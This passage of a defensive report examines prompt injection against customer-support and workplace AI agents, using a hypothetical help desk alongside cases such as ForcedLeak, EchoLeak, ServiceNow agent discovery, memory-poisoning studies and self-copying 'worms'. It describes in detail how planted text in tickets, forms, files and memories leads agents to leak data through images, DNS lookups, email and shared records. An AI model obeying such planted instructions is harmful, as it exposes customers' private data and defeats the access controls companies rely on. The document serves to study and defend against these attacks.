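Each layer clearly adds something. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, but their figures contradict this. Used separately, the three layers lower the attack success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, or 79.6 in total, while the full system lowers it by 60.1. The full system's success rate is still lower than the 17.3% expected if each layer stopped the same share of attacks whether or not the others were present.

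The false alarm rates are harder to explain, because the full system blocked fewer harmless questions than the message check did alone, and adding checks shouldn't unblock anything. The published explanation is that source ranking leaves fewer attacks for the last layer to handle, but that doesn't seem to account for harmless questions, which contain no attacks. The test used only 224 harmless questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

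Of the 284 test attacks, 32 got past the full system. Twelve used wording that the message check didn't detect, and eight hid a mild suggestion in a retrieved document instead of an explicit command. Seven changed the chatbot's manner too little to trigger the response check, and the other five built up over several turns of conversation. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who studied the filters would probably do better.

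Two design choices would cause trouble at Larkfield. The system ranks retrieved passages above the user's message, so a poisoned article would outrank Marek's request. OpenAI, in contrast, ranks tool results below the user's message. The last layer also checks only the text of the reply, and the agent may already have changed a record or sent an email before writing it.

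## How a planted instruction becomes a data leak

If Marek's agent follows the request in ticket 4131, it opens Ines's ticket and copies her words into its reply to the attacker. The theft requires the agent to read something private and then move it somewhere the attacker can read it. If the second step fails, Ines's words stay inside Larkfield even though the agent followed the attacker's instruction.

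### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes when such a theft is possible. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can control, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls it lethal because an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data.

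Marek's agent has all three parts of the trifecta, since it can open any customer's records, reads tickets from strangers, and sends replies. Taking away any one of them prevents the theft. An agent that answers only from public help articles has no private data to leak, and one that only shows Marek plain-text summaries and has no other tools can't send anything to the attacker. The trifecta covers only theft, however. A misled agent that can't send data out can still issue a refund or delete a record.

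A company may combine the three without noticing. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, which makes it easy to add tools from different makers. One tool may supply the private data and another a way to send it out, and neither maker controls the combination. A single tool can also supply all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which an attacker can file. It could also read private code and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

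By June 2025, Willison had counted more than a dozen products with this problem, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, though the models could still follow planted instructions. Willison has little faith in detectors advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since that would be a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

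Most published cases are demonstrations by companies that sell protection for AI agents and so benefit if the danger looks large. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports but finds Zenity's email attack on the copy of McKinsey's agent sobering. Most vendors of the attacked products issued fixes or confirmed the behavior, which is stronger evidence that the attacks worked. Even so, a demonstration shows that a leak was possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

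### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

The most fully described case closely resembles ticket 4131. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published an attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's family of AI agents. He set up two agents that come with the product and made them available only to an administrator. One reads and summarizes incident tickets to categorize them. The other can read, create and update tickets and other task records.

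Costello also created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with a planted instruction in the description field. The instruction told the agent to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket and get help from other agents if necessary.

The attack began when the administrator gave the first agent a routine task involving this ticket. That agent's job was only to read and summarize, but ServiceNow has a feature called agent discovery for tasks that one agent can't finish alone. A component called the Orchestrator searches for another suitable agent, and here it found the one that manages records. That agent opened the restricted ticket and wrote its contents into the attacker's ticket. The attacker then only had to log in and read them.

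ServiceNow's access rules all worked. They stopped the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket but let the agents open it, because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the job. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with two agents acting as deputies. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Giving each agent a narrow job normally limits what a planted instruction can do. Agent discovery removed that limit, because a misled agent could use another agent's tools. The default settings met all three conditions for discovery: the language model supported it, the agents belonged to the same team, and each agent was marked as discoverable. ServiceNow's software puts agents in one team automatically when an administrator publishes them to the same chat channel, and AppOmni notes that users often don't realize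 this.

The planted text also had to name the restricted ticket. That was easy in the test because the two tickets had consecutive numbers. An outsider could guess valid ticket numbers on many help desks, but wouldn't know which tickets held anything valuable.

Costello got further with more complex instructions. In one test, an agent gave the attacker's account the administrator role, which would let the attacker read restricted tickets without an agent. On a system that could send email, the agents sent the contents of records to an outside address.

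ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it revised its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risk but left agent discovery on by default. Costello thinks companies should have to switch it on themselves.

ServiceNow's position makes some sense because the product is built for specialized agents to share work and administrators can change all the settings involved. But a default setting matters more when few people know it exists, and an administrator who lets two agents cooperate probably doesn't intend to let everyone who can file a ticket read other people's tickets.

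AppOmni recommends that tools which change records or send email run in supervised mode, where a person approves each action. In Costello's test, supervised mode would have shown the administrator a proposal to overwrite a ticket's description during a task that only required choosing a category, which should look odd to anyone who reads it. A ServiceNow system setting, off by default, can cancel this protection. When it is on, any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised.

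AppOmni also suggests splitting agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call on one that can edit any record. An attack could still misuse the tools within the team. Costello told AdExchanger that human approval is the only real fix, but acknowledged that it removes much of the benefit of automation.

### Supabase and the developer's agent

A ticket that can do little harm through the support team's tools may be dangerous when a developer's agent reads it. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites and apps. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer connects Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to the company's database through Supabase's MCP server, then asks the agent to list the latest support tickets.

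The people in this scenario had sensible permissions. According to Pomerium, which sells access controls, a customer could create only their own ticket and messages, and the support employee could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. The developer's agent, however, used a role called service_role, which could run any command on any table.

A planted message in one ticket told the agent to read a table of integration tokens, which are secret keys that let other services connect to the company's systems. The agent read the table and posted the keys as a new message in the ticket. This leaked the keys, because customers could read the ticket's replies. A support employee handling the ticket without the agent couldn't have read the keys, because the employee's role had no access to them.

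General Analysis wrote that the agent's role bypasses row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows each user may see. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denied that MCP bypasses these rules but conceded that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The two accounts are compatible because the rules still applied to ordinary users, and the agent's role, service_role, is exempt from them by design.

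Supabase had already offered a read-only mode, in which the agent can't write to the database. Willison points out that this removes one part of the trifecta, because the agent can no longer post the keys in the ticket. Even in read-only mode, Supabase treats prompt injection as the main concern. The agent can still read the keys, and a coding agent may have another tool, such as one that opens web pages, that can send them to an attacker.

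In its response, Supabase said its engineers had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had tested this on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. They had also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

Supabase now tells developers never to connect an AI agent directly to live customer data, and to use a test database or a copy with the personal details disguised instead. This would have kept the real keys out of reach, but it also stops developers from using the agent to investigate a real customer's problem. Supabase first argued about the set-up in the demonstration, then accepted that many people who build apps with AI have only one database and develop directly on it.

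Supabase also recommends approving every tool call by hand, but warns that people get tired of this and that part of a call may be off screen. In September 2025 it planned access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a production mode that would restrict risky actions when a project contains customer data. It said no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

### Three attacks through one Salesforce form

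An attacker who files a support ticket can often read the replies, but one who fills in a sales form usually can't and needs another way to get the data out. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts such a form on a company's website, where people such as conference visitors can leave contact details. Salesforce stores each entry as a lead, meaning a possible customer. Employees may later ask an agent about that lead, using one built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform.

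In July 2025 Noma Labs, the research group of a company that sells AI security, reported an attack through this form. *ForcedLeak* (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 on a standard ten-point scale. The planted text stayed in the lead until an employee asked the agent about that lead. Willison (2025) recounts that the text combined a request for other leads' email addresses with harmless questions, including one about mixing colors. It then directed the agent to end its answer with an image.

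The data got out through the image. A web browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, without the employee having to click anything, and sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it. An agent can put stolen text in that address. The attacker, who runs the server, then finds the text in the server's log.

Salesforce defended against this with a list of the domains from which its pages could load images, but one domain on the list had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers bought it for $5. The browser then treated their server as trusted.

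By September 8, 2025, Salesforce had re-secured the expired domain and begun enforcing Trusted URLs, which stops agents from sending output to addresses a company hasn't approved. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that companies were also advised to check their existing leads for unusual entries. This was necessary because the fix didn't remove text already planted. Varonis, another security company, noted that the patch didn't change how agents process their context.

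In April 2026 Capsule Security, which also sells protection for agents, published the next attack, PipeLeak. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*, the entry point was again a public lead form that accepted any text from people who hadn't logged in. When an employee asked the agent to process the lead, the agent sent lead data out by email. Trusted URLs didn't prevent this because the agent didn't need to load anything from a web address.

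Claw Times reports that Salesforce responded by fixing "the specific scenario described" and requiring human confirmation by default when an agent sends email. The confirmation requirement is broader than a list of trusted addresses because it doesn't depend on recognizing a bad destination, but it covers only data sent by email.

In September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack that again started from the lead form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the site's name, and the lookup eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns the domain therefore receives any stolen text placed in the name, even if the program never loads the page. The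 method bypassed Trusted URLs. Zenity had reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce fixed it in August.

Between July 2025 and August 2026, Salesforce closed three routes through which instructions submitted in the same web form could make its agent leak data. Each fix was useful, but none stopped the agent from following instructions that a stranger had typed into the form. Removing the form isn't attractive either, since companies put it on their websites to hear from strangers.

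### ShareLeak in Copilot Studio

Capsule published a second attack, ShareLeak, alongside PipeLeak, and OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) lists the two together in its register of AI incidents. ShareLeak targeted agents made with Copilot Studio. The attacker filled in a form connected to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists, and entered text in the comment field that imitated a system message. The agent then collected customer data and emailed it to the attacker.

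Capsule reported ShareLeak on November 24, 2025, seven months after Microsoft fixed Zenity's email attack on a Copilot Studio agent. It was therefore reasonable for Sharbat to expect that other wordings would get through. However, ShareLeak came in through a form instead of email, and the earlier fix may not have covered forms.

Microsoft patched ShareLeak on January 15, 2026, and a week later published *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known software flaws. The flaw is numbered CVE-2026-21520 and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Customers didn't have to install anything because Microsoft runs the service and applied the fix itself.

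Claw Times claims that the patch didn't fully stop the leak, while Security Boulevard describes the flaw as fixed. Capsule found that data leaked even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behavior as suspicious, so a warning doesn't prevent a leak unless the software also stops the action in time. Claw Times may have based its claim on this finding, but the finding doesn't show that the attack still worked after January.

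Many security teams use the CVE catalogue to track what they need to check. PipeLeak had no CVE number when Capsule published it, and ServiceNow had classed its own case as intended behavior. A team that followed only the catalogue could have learned about ShareLeak but missed two very similar risks in products it used.

### Jira tickets and Atlassian's Rovo

Atlassian makes Confluence, a wiki, and Jira, which many companies use to track support requests and software bugs. Its AI agent, Rovo, works across both. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described how Rovo could send tickets and wiki pages to an attacker's website.

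In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide to managing a backlog of work and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. The guide contained a hidden instruction. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to the end of a web address belonging to the attacker, and opened that address. No one had to approve the action. When the user returned to the chat later, it showed only the suggested ticket updates.

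PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file, but it names support tickets as another possible source of the planted text. That is plausible because Rovo reads tickets with the same permissions. Larkfield's attacker would prefer a ticket, since nobody there would have to find and upload a file.

The underlying fault was that Rovo could open an address it had composed itself. An address composed during the job can contain data the agent has just read, unlike one that a person typed or that appears in search results. Turning off web search for the whole company didn't help, because the setting disabled the search but left the tool that opens the results available.

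PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23, 2026, and received a case number and thanks. It followed up several times over more than two months, heard nothing further, and published while Rovo was still vulnerable. Rovo could also display images from outside addresses, so blocking only the page-opening tool would have left another way for data to leak.

Two days after PromptArmor's article, Varonis published a related attack called RovoBlast, which Atlassian has fixed. The attacker put the instruction in a link rather than a stored ticket. When an employee clicked the link, it filled in Rovo's chat box with the instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* explains that the data left through Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites on its own. In the logs, the theft looked much like ordinary research.

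### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An earlier attack, EchoLeak, had made image leaks widely known. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and documents. The planted text arrived in an email. According to Zenity, Copilot placed private data in an image address that went through a trusted Microsoft domain, and the image loaded without a click. The security group Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025, and Willison (2025) confirms in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June.

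ForcedLeak had exploited a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled. EchoLeak used a site that Microsoft still owned, but that site would forward requests to another server. An approved list has to exclude such sites too, which is harder than removing expired domains. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, June 2026) described another Copilot leak that used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as the relay, this time after one click on a link.

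Aim Labs, now called Cato AI Labs, then found three more ways to leak data from Copilot. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that one again used an image fetched through Bing. In another, Copilot saved a file containing a link with private data in its address, and Microsoft's background software later opened the link, even if the chat had ended. The third ran code that contacted the attacker's server, although Microsoft had described the code's environment as having no outgoing connections. Microsoft patched all three between September 17 and November 15. No one has reported a theft that used them.

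### Comparing the ways out

Some older attacks needed the victim to act. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes a case from Slack, a workplace chat service, in which the assistant displayed a link with a secret key in its address. The key reached the attacker only if the user clicked the link. Most later attacks did not need a click.

| Way out | When the data leaves | What can block it | Examples |
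|---|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | When a person clicks | Removing links to unapproved sites | Slack |
| Image in an answer | When the browser displays the answer | Loading images only from approved sites that don't relay requests | ForcedLeak, EchoLeak |
| Web page opened by the agent | During the tool call | Refusing addresses that the agent composed | Rovo |
| Domain name lookup | Before any page loads | Looking up only approved names | SalesBleed |
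| Email | When the agent sends it | Limiting recipients or requiring approval | PipeLeak, ShareLeak |
| Record the attacker can read | When the attacker opens the record | Read-only access or approval of changes | ServiceNow, Supabase |

Images and links are the easiest features to give up. A support agent can usually work without displaying images from unknown websites, so a vendor can block them for every customer at once. Details such as expired domains, relays and name lookups make the block difficult to get right. Leaks through images and links tend to be small because a URL can hold only so much text, though a few secret keys or email addresses fit easily.

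Email can carry much more, including whole files. Larkfield could let the agent email only the customer who opened the ticket. This would block an attacker who wanted Ines's records sent to an unrelated address, but it wouldn't stop ticket 4131, which the attacker opened. Marek could approve each reply instead, but he would have to notice that a few sentences about blank invoices came from someone else's ticket.

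Writing stolen data into a record is the hardest method to detect from outside, because the data never leaves the company's own software. A firewall that watches for strange websites won't detect it, and the attacker reads the stolen text through a normal login. The method works only if the attacker can see the record, so it suits tickets better than sales forms. It also leaves a copy of the stolen text in the ticket, which an investigator can find unless the attacker can delete it.

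An agent can also set up a later leak without sending out any private data itself. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Michael Bargury of Zenity, who planted support cases in a Salesforce system. When a sales employee asked the agent for the latest cases, it replaced customers' email addresses with ones at a domain the attacker controlled. The company's later messages to those customers would go to the attacker. Checking outgoing data during the agent's job wouldn't reveal this, so the company would have to review changes to contact details.

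Sometimes the attacker may not need a planted command that conflicts with the agent's instructions. Rankiteo's *AI Workflow Identity Hijacking Lets Attackers Steal Sensitive Data Without Prompt Injection* summarizes research that Noma Labs published in September 2026. It describes ordinary-looking requests sent to support inboxes and web forms, which automated workflows answered with confidential data because nothing checked whether the sender was entitled to it. In a support inbox, the data leaves in a normal reply, so the support desk can't close that route without also ending its replies to customers.

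## How planted instructions persist and spread

Marek closes ticket 4131 after the agent replies to the attacker, but closing a ticket doesn't delete its text, which may stay in the store and affect every agent that reads it. An agent may also save the text in long-term memory or copy it into a summary or article that other agents read later.

### A poisoned document that stays in the store

If search returns a poisoned article for r requests a day and the agent acts on it with probability q, the expected number of successful attacks over t days is

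r × q × t

In an invented example where an agent retrieves a planted article for 20 requests a day and follows its instructions 2% of the time, the attack would succeed about 12 times in 30 days. Finding the article in 15 days would halve that number. A success rate that looks low in a single test can still do a lot of harm if nobody removes the article.

### Long-term memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If Marek's agent saves the attacker's false refund rule as a note, it may apply the rule to other customers even after Larkfield deletes the ticket.

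Saving a planted instruction to memory can also make the model trust it more. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that software inserts saved memories into the system prompt of later sessions. Text from a ticket first reaches the model as a tool result, which models learn to trust least. Once saved, it appears alongside the operator's own instructions, where defenses that check only tool results miss it.

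Das and colleagues tested an attack called Trojan Hippo on an assistant that could read and send email. The attacker sent one email, and its planted text entered the assistant's memory when the user asked it to read the inbox. The assistant then went through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned private details about money, health, a legal matter, tax or identity. The attack counted as successful only if the assistant emailed all those details to the attacker.

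The table shows the attack success rate after 100 harmless sessions. The researchers prepared the emails separately for the first two models, then reused the GPT-5-mini emails on GPT-5.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved facts, all shown to the model each time | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts, found by search | 80% | 85% | 0% |
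| Passages from past conversations, found by search | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Past conversations kept in the context until it is full | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate didn't steadily decline as harmless sessions accumulated, though it depended heavily on their order. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory, and of using a program that revised each email for up to 40 rounds.

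In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often assistants saved a false memory about the user, retrieved it later and acted on it. When the memory concerned an action, such as where to upload files, GPT-5.5 saved it 91.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 6.5%. Across six models, related requests retrieved the memory at least 94% of the time, and the model then acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. Unrelated requests retrieved it at most 18% of the time. For related requests, the whole attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending mostly on how often the model saved the memory.

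The researchers also repeated some successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each site saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the live products were vulnerable, but it isn't a typical success rate because the test used only attacks that had already worked.

### ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

*ZombieAgent* describes a memory attack on ChatGPT by Radware, a company that sells security products. OpenAI had already tried to prevent such attacks by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in chats that used Connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail and Jira. But a file that the user uploaded could still change the memory.

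Radware's file led ChatGPT to save two rules. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker before answering each message and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. OpenAI's restriction on combining memory and Gmail applied in only one order, so ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. The user had to upload the file only once.

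A Jira ticket read through a Connector probably couldn't have planted these rules, but a file attached to the ticket could have if an employee had uploaded it to ChatGPT.

Radware also demonstrated a way to spread an attack by email. ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which mailed the planted text to each one. ChatGPT didn't have to copy the text, but the attack depended on it sending the addresses to the attacker. Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, OpenAI fixed them on December 16, and Radware (2026) announced them on January 8.

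### From a ticket summary to a help article

Suppose the attacker files a ticket containing the false refund rule and an instruction for anyone writing about the problem to repeat the rule. Marek's agent resolves the ticket and saves a summary that includes the rule. On Friday, another agent drafts an article from the week's resolved tickets and lists the rule as a troubleshooting step. An employee finds the draft clear and publishes it, and the software adds it to the search index.

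The next week, a colleague's agent finds the article, applies the rule to another customer's ticket and writes its own summary. When the drafting agent next updates the article, it finds two tickets that seem to confirm the rule.

At ServiceNow, one agent recruited another during a single job, but Larkfield's agents could run days apart because the stored text connects them. A false rule may also survive copying better than an instruction because summaries are supposed to preserve the facts of a case. An agent that ignores the request to repeat the rule may still record the rule as one of those facts.

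### Tests of self-copying text

Researchers first studied this kind of copying in email. *Here Comes the AI Worm*, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, introduced Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) explains that the worm spreads when an email assistant retrieves a message with planted text, leaks data and forwards the text to the next assistant.

Newer models can still copy planted text. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attack system got agents to repeat it in emails, files and Slack messages. The tests used research versions of GPT-5.4-mini and, for Slack, GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw the copying only in simulations, and its published examples show one agent repeating the text rather than a chain of agents.

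Håkon Måløy demonstrated similar copying in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) explains that Copilot followed hidden instructions in a source document and copied them into the new one. Anyone who used the new document as a source could trigger the attack again. Microsoft confirmed the behavior, but two attempted fixes failed, and the problem was still unfixed when Måløy published the findings after 144 days.

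Other attacks target files that an agent loads automatically. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes planted text that an agent writes into its own startup file and passes on to other agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents. The text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Running the agent in a temporary, isolated environment prevented the full attack. The most specific warning in the prompt reduced success only from 65% to 37%.

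Summarizing doesn't reliably remove planted text either. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used a program to find wording whose meaning survived summarizing and paraphrasing. Their attack spread without human help through three agents in a row, including agents built on different frameworks. The models they name are older and smaller, and they give no figures for how much better the optimized wording survived.

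The closest test to Larkfield's case is *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, some of them in customer support. Each person had an assistant with its own memory. The assistants couldn't communicate, but their users exchanged files. The researchers planted text in one file and checked which assistants saved the attacker's goal in memory.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the planted goal reached 38% of assistants and passed through at least four in a row in 24% of runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, those figures were 98% and 76%. Each chain of Luna assistants had about a 71% chance of continuing at each step, so about half of the remaining chains ended every two steps. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, some chains reached eight assistants.

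These results depended on a web service run by the attacker. The planted text told each assistant to send its new files to the service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. Without the service, the text degraded as assistants paraphrased it. A company can block access to the service by restricting which websites its agents may contact.

The attack was also expensive to develop for newer models. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find wording that worked on Luna. They stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of attacks were reaching a second assistant.

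The results support the idea that false claims survive better than instructions. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants saved the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it.

| Step at Larkfield | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent copies planted text into a ticket summary | Demonstrated with emails and files; inferred for ticket summaries |
| Another agent copies it into a draft article | Demonstrated with Word documents and shared files; inferred for help articles |
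| An employee publishes the draft | Inferred |
| Search returns the article | Demonstrated with documents written by attackers; inferred for articles written by agents |
| A third agent relies on the article | Demonstrated with poisoned documents; inferred for this kind of article |
| That agent passes the text on again | Demonstrated with shared files, mostly with the attacker's web service |

None of these experiments followed planted text from a support ticket through a published article to another agent's search.

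### Finding everything derived from a ticket

To remove the false rule, Larkfield has to find the original ticket and everything that agents or employees wrote after reading it. It then has to do the same for each of those items. The search can be written as

S_(k+1) = S_k ∪ W(S_k)

where S_0 contains only the original ticket and W(S_k) is everything written in jobs that used an item from S_k. The search ends when it finds nothing new.

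To compile this list, Larkfield needs a record of which tickets, passages and memories were in the context each time an agent wrote something, and of what employees copied into articles. Provenance labels added at import don't provide this information.

The list will contain many harmless items. If a poisoned article reached 200 jobs and each produced a reply and a summary, Larkfield would have 400 items to check, even if the agent usually ignored the false rule. It would also have to check any articles based on those summaries and delete the matching entries from the search index.

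Memories can be harder to clean. Das and colleagues note that users can read an explicit list of facts but can't inspect some searchable memories. Mem0, the system the researchers used for extracted facts, also merges new facts with old ones, so a false claim might alter a genuine memory. Larkfield would then have to restore an earlier version of that memory.

A poisoned file can put planted instructions back into the agents' memories after they have been cleared. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one file spread the attack for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. In some runs, the attack stopped spreading for more than 20 steps and then resumed because the poisoned files were still in use. Larkfield should pause its agents' memory and article drafting until it has cleaned both the memories and the documents.

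Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* recommends recording the source of every memory and quarantining corrupted data quickly. Quarantine would let Larkfield remove suspect items from search while keeping them as evidence.

If Larkfield has no such records, it can scan for similar text. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an existing classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that looked like instructions. A false refund rule would probably be harder to recognize. Larkfield could instead restore a backup from before the attacker filed the ticket, but it would lose everything useful its agents had saved since.

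### Limiting what agents may save

Das and colleagues tested four controls and measured how they affected seven kinds of ordinary tasks. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable past conversations.

| Control | Attack success | Average task success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | The agent can't recall its own earlier advice |
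| Save nothing after reading outside text | 5% | 71% | The agent forgets what it learned in that session |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Longer memories lose information |
| Label untrusted memories and block sending after the agent reads them or outside text | 0% | 71% | The agent can't read the inbox and then send a reply |

The length limit gave no protection when Gemini kept an explicit list of facts, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time. The labels come with a proof that this kind of attack can't succeed if the software labels everything derived from untrusted text. The proof doesn't cover an agent that saves such text without the label.

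Larkfield's agent reads outside text in almost every job, so its memory would be of little use if it couldn't save anything afterwards. If it couldn't send messages afterwards, Marek would have to send the replies. Allowing the agent to save only Marek's messages would interfere less, but it couldn't remember how it had solved earlier tickets. Marek could also defeat this control by pasting a customer's paragraph into a request.

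Larkfield could also tell the model not to form memories from outside text. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, an optimized set of such rules cut GPT-5.5's rate of saving false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.2%. Attacks rewritten to get around the rules raised the rate to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and 64.6% on Kimi K2.6. Users could still save memories when they asked to.

Zha and Wang propose a stricter check outside the model. An agent may save structured entries that pass the check, but its free-form summaries can't become trusted memory. Combined with other restrictions, this blocked all their attacks on the one framework where they tested it. They report that ordinary work continued but give no measurements.

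Larkfield could let its agent save only an error code, a software version and the number of an approved article. This would preserve some useful knowledge about past repairs and leave no room for a paragraph of instructions. The attacker could still supply a false error code, and the agent would lose the explanation of why a repair worked.

For articles, Larkfield could give the drafting agent only messages that employees wrote themselves. This would exclude the attacker's ticket and the first agent's summary, though the false rule could still get through if an employee had repeated it. It would also exclude customers' descriptions of their problems, which often contain the words that other customers use when they search for help.

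## Attacks recorded outside research

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in researchers' tests, which show that an attack can work on a particular system. Text planted on a public website shows that somebody has tried to influence AI systems, perhaps without success. Only a case with a victim shows that an attack has done harm, and few such cases are public.

Public records can blur these differences. The OECD register classes the ShareLeak and PipeLeak attacks on Microsoft and Salesforce agents as an incident with direct harm, on the grounds that someone exploited the flaws in practice. The register labels this explanation as AI-generated. Both attacks came from Capsule's research, so the entry is weak evidence that any customer lost data.

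### The Cline compromise

The clearest case of harm through a ticket-like system involves Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can report a problem by opening an issue. On December 21, 2025, they added an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues and reply to them.

Cline published its own account of what followed, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands (direct commands to a computer's operating system). On GitHub itself, the agent could only read the code and write to issues. It had no access to the credentials Cline uses to publish new versions.

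The shell commands gave an attacker a way around those limits. An instruction planted in an issue title could get the agent to run the attacker's program. That program could replace files in a cache, a shared store that GitHub jobs use to avoid downloading the same files each time. Cline's nightly release job, which had the publishing credentials, would later load and run the replaced files.

Cline's software also pasted the issue title into the agent's prompt, so Claude received the stranger's title in the same message as Cline's directions. Unlike a ticket at Larkfield, the title was not marked as a tool result, so training a model to distrust tool results would probably not have helped.

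The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and describes it in *Clinejection*. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent carried out the planted instruction every time. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and sent three more messages over the next five weeks, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

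Cline also began to replace its publishing credentials. On npm, the public registry from which programmers install Cline's command-line version, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, but it didn't list the exposed token and showed no active ones. On February 10 someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

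At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package included one extra command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline reported that the package contained no malicious code and that nobody had accessed user data.

The security company StepSecurity detected the package at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after its release, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Some may have been repeat or automated installations, so the number of people affected is unknown. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw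 installations that day.

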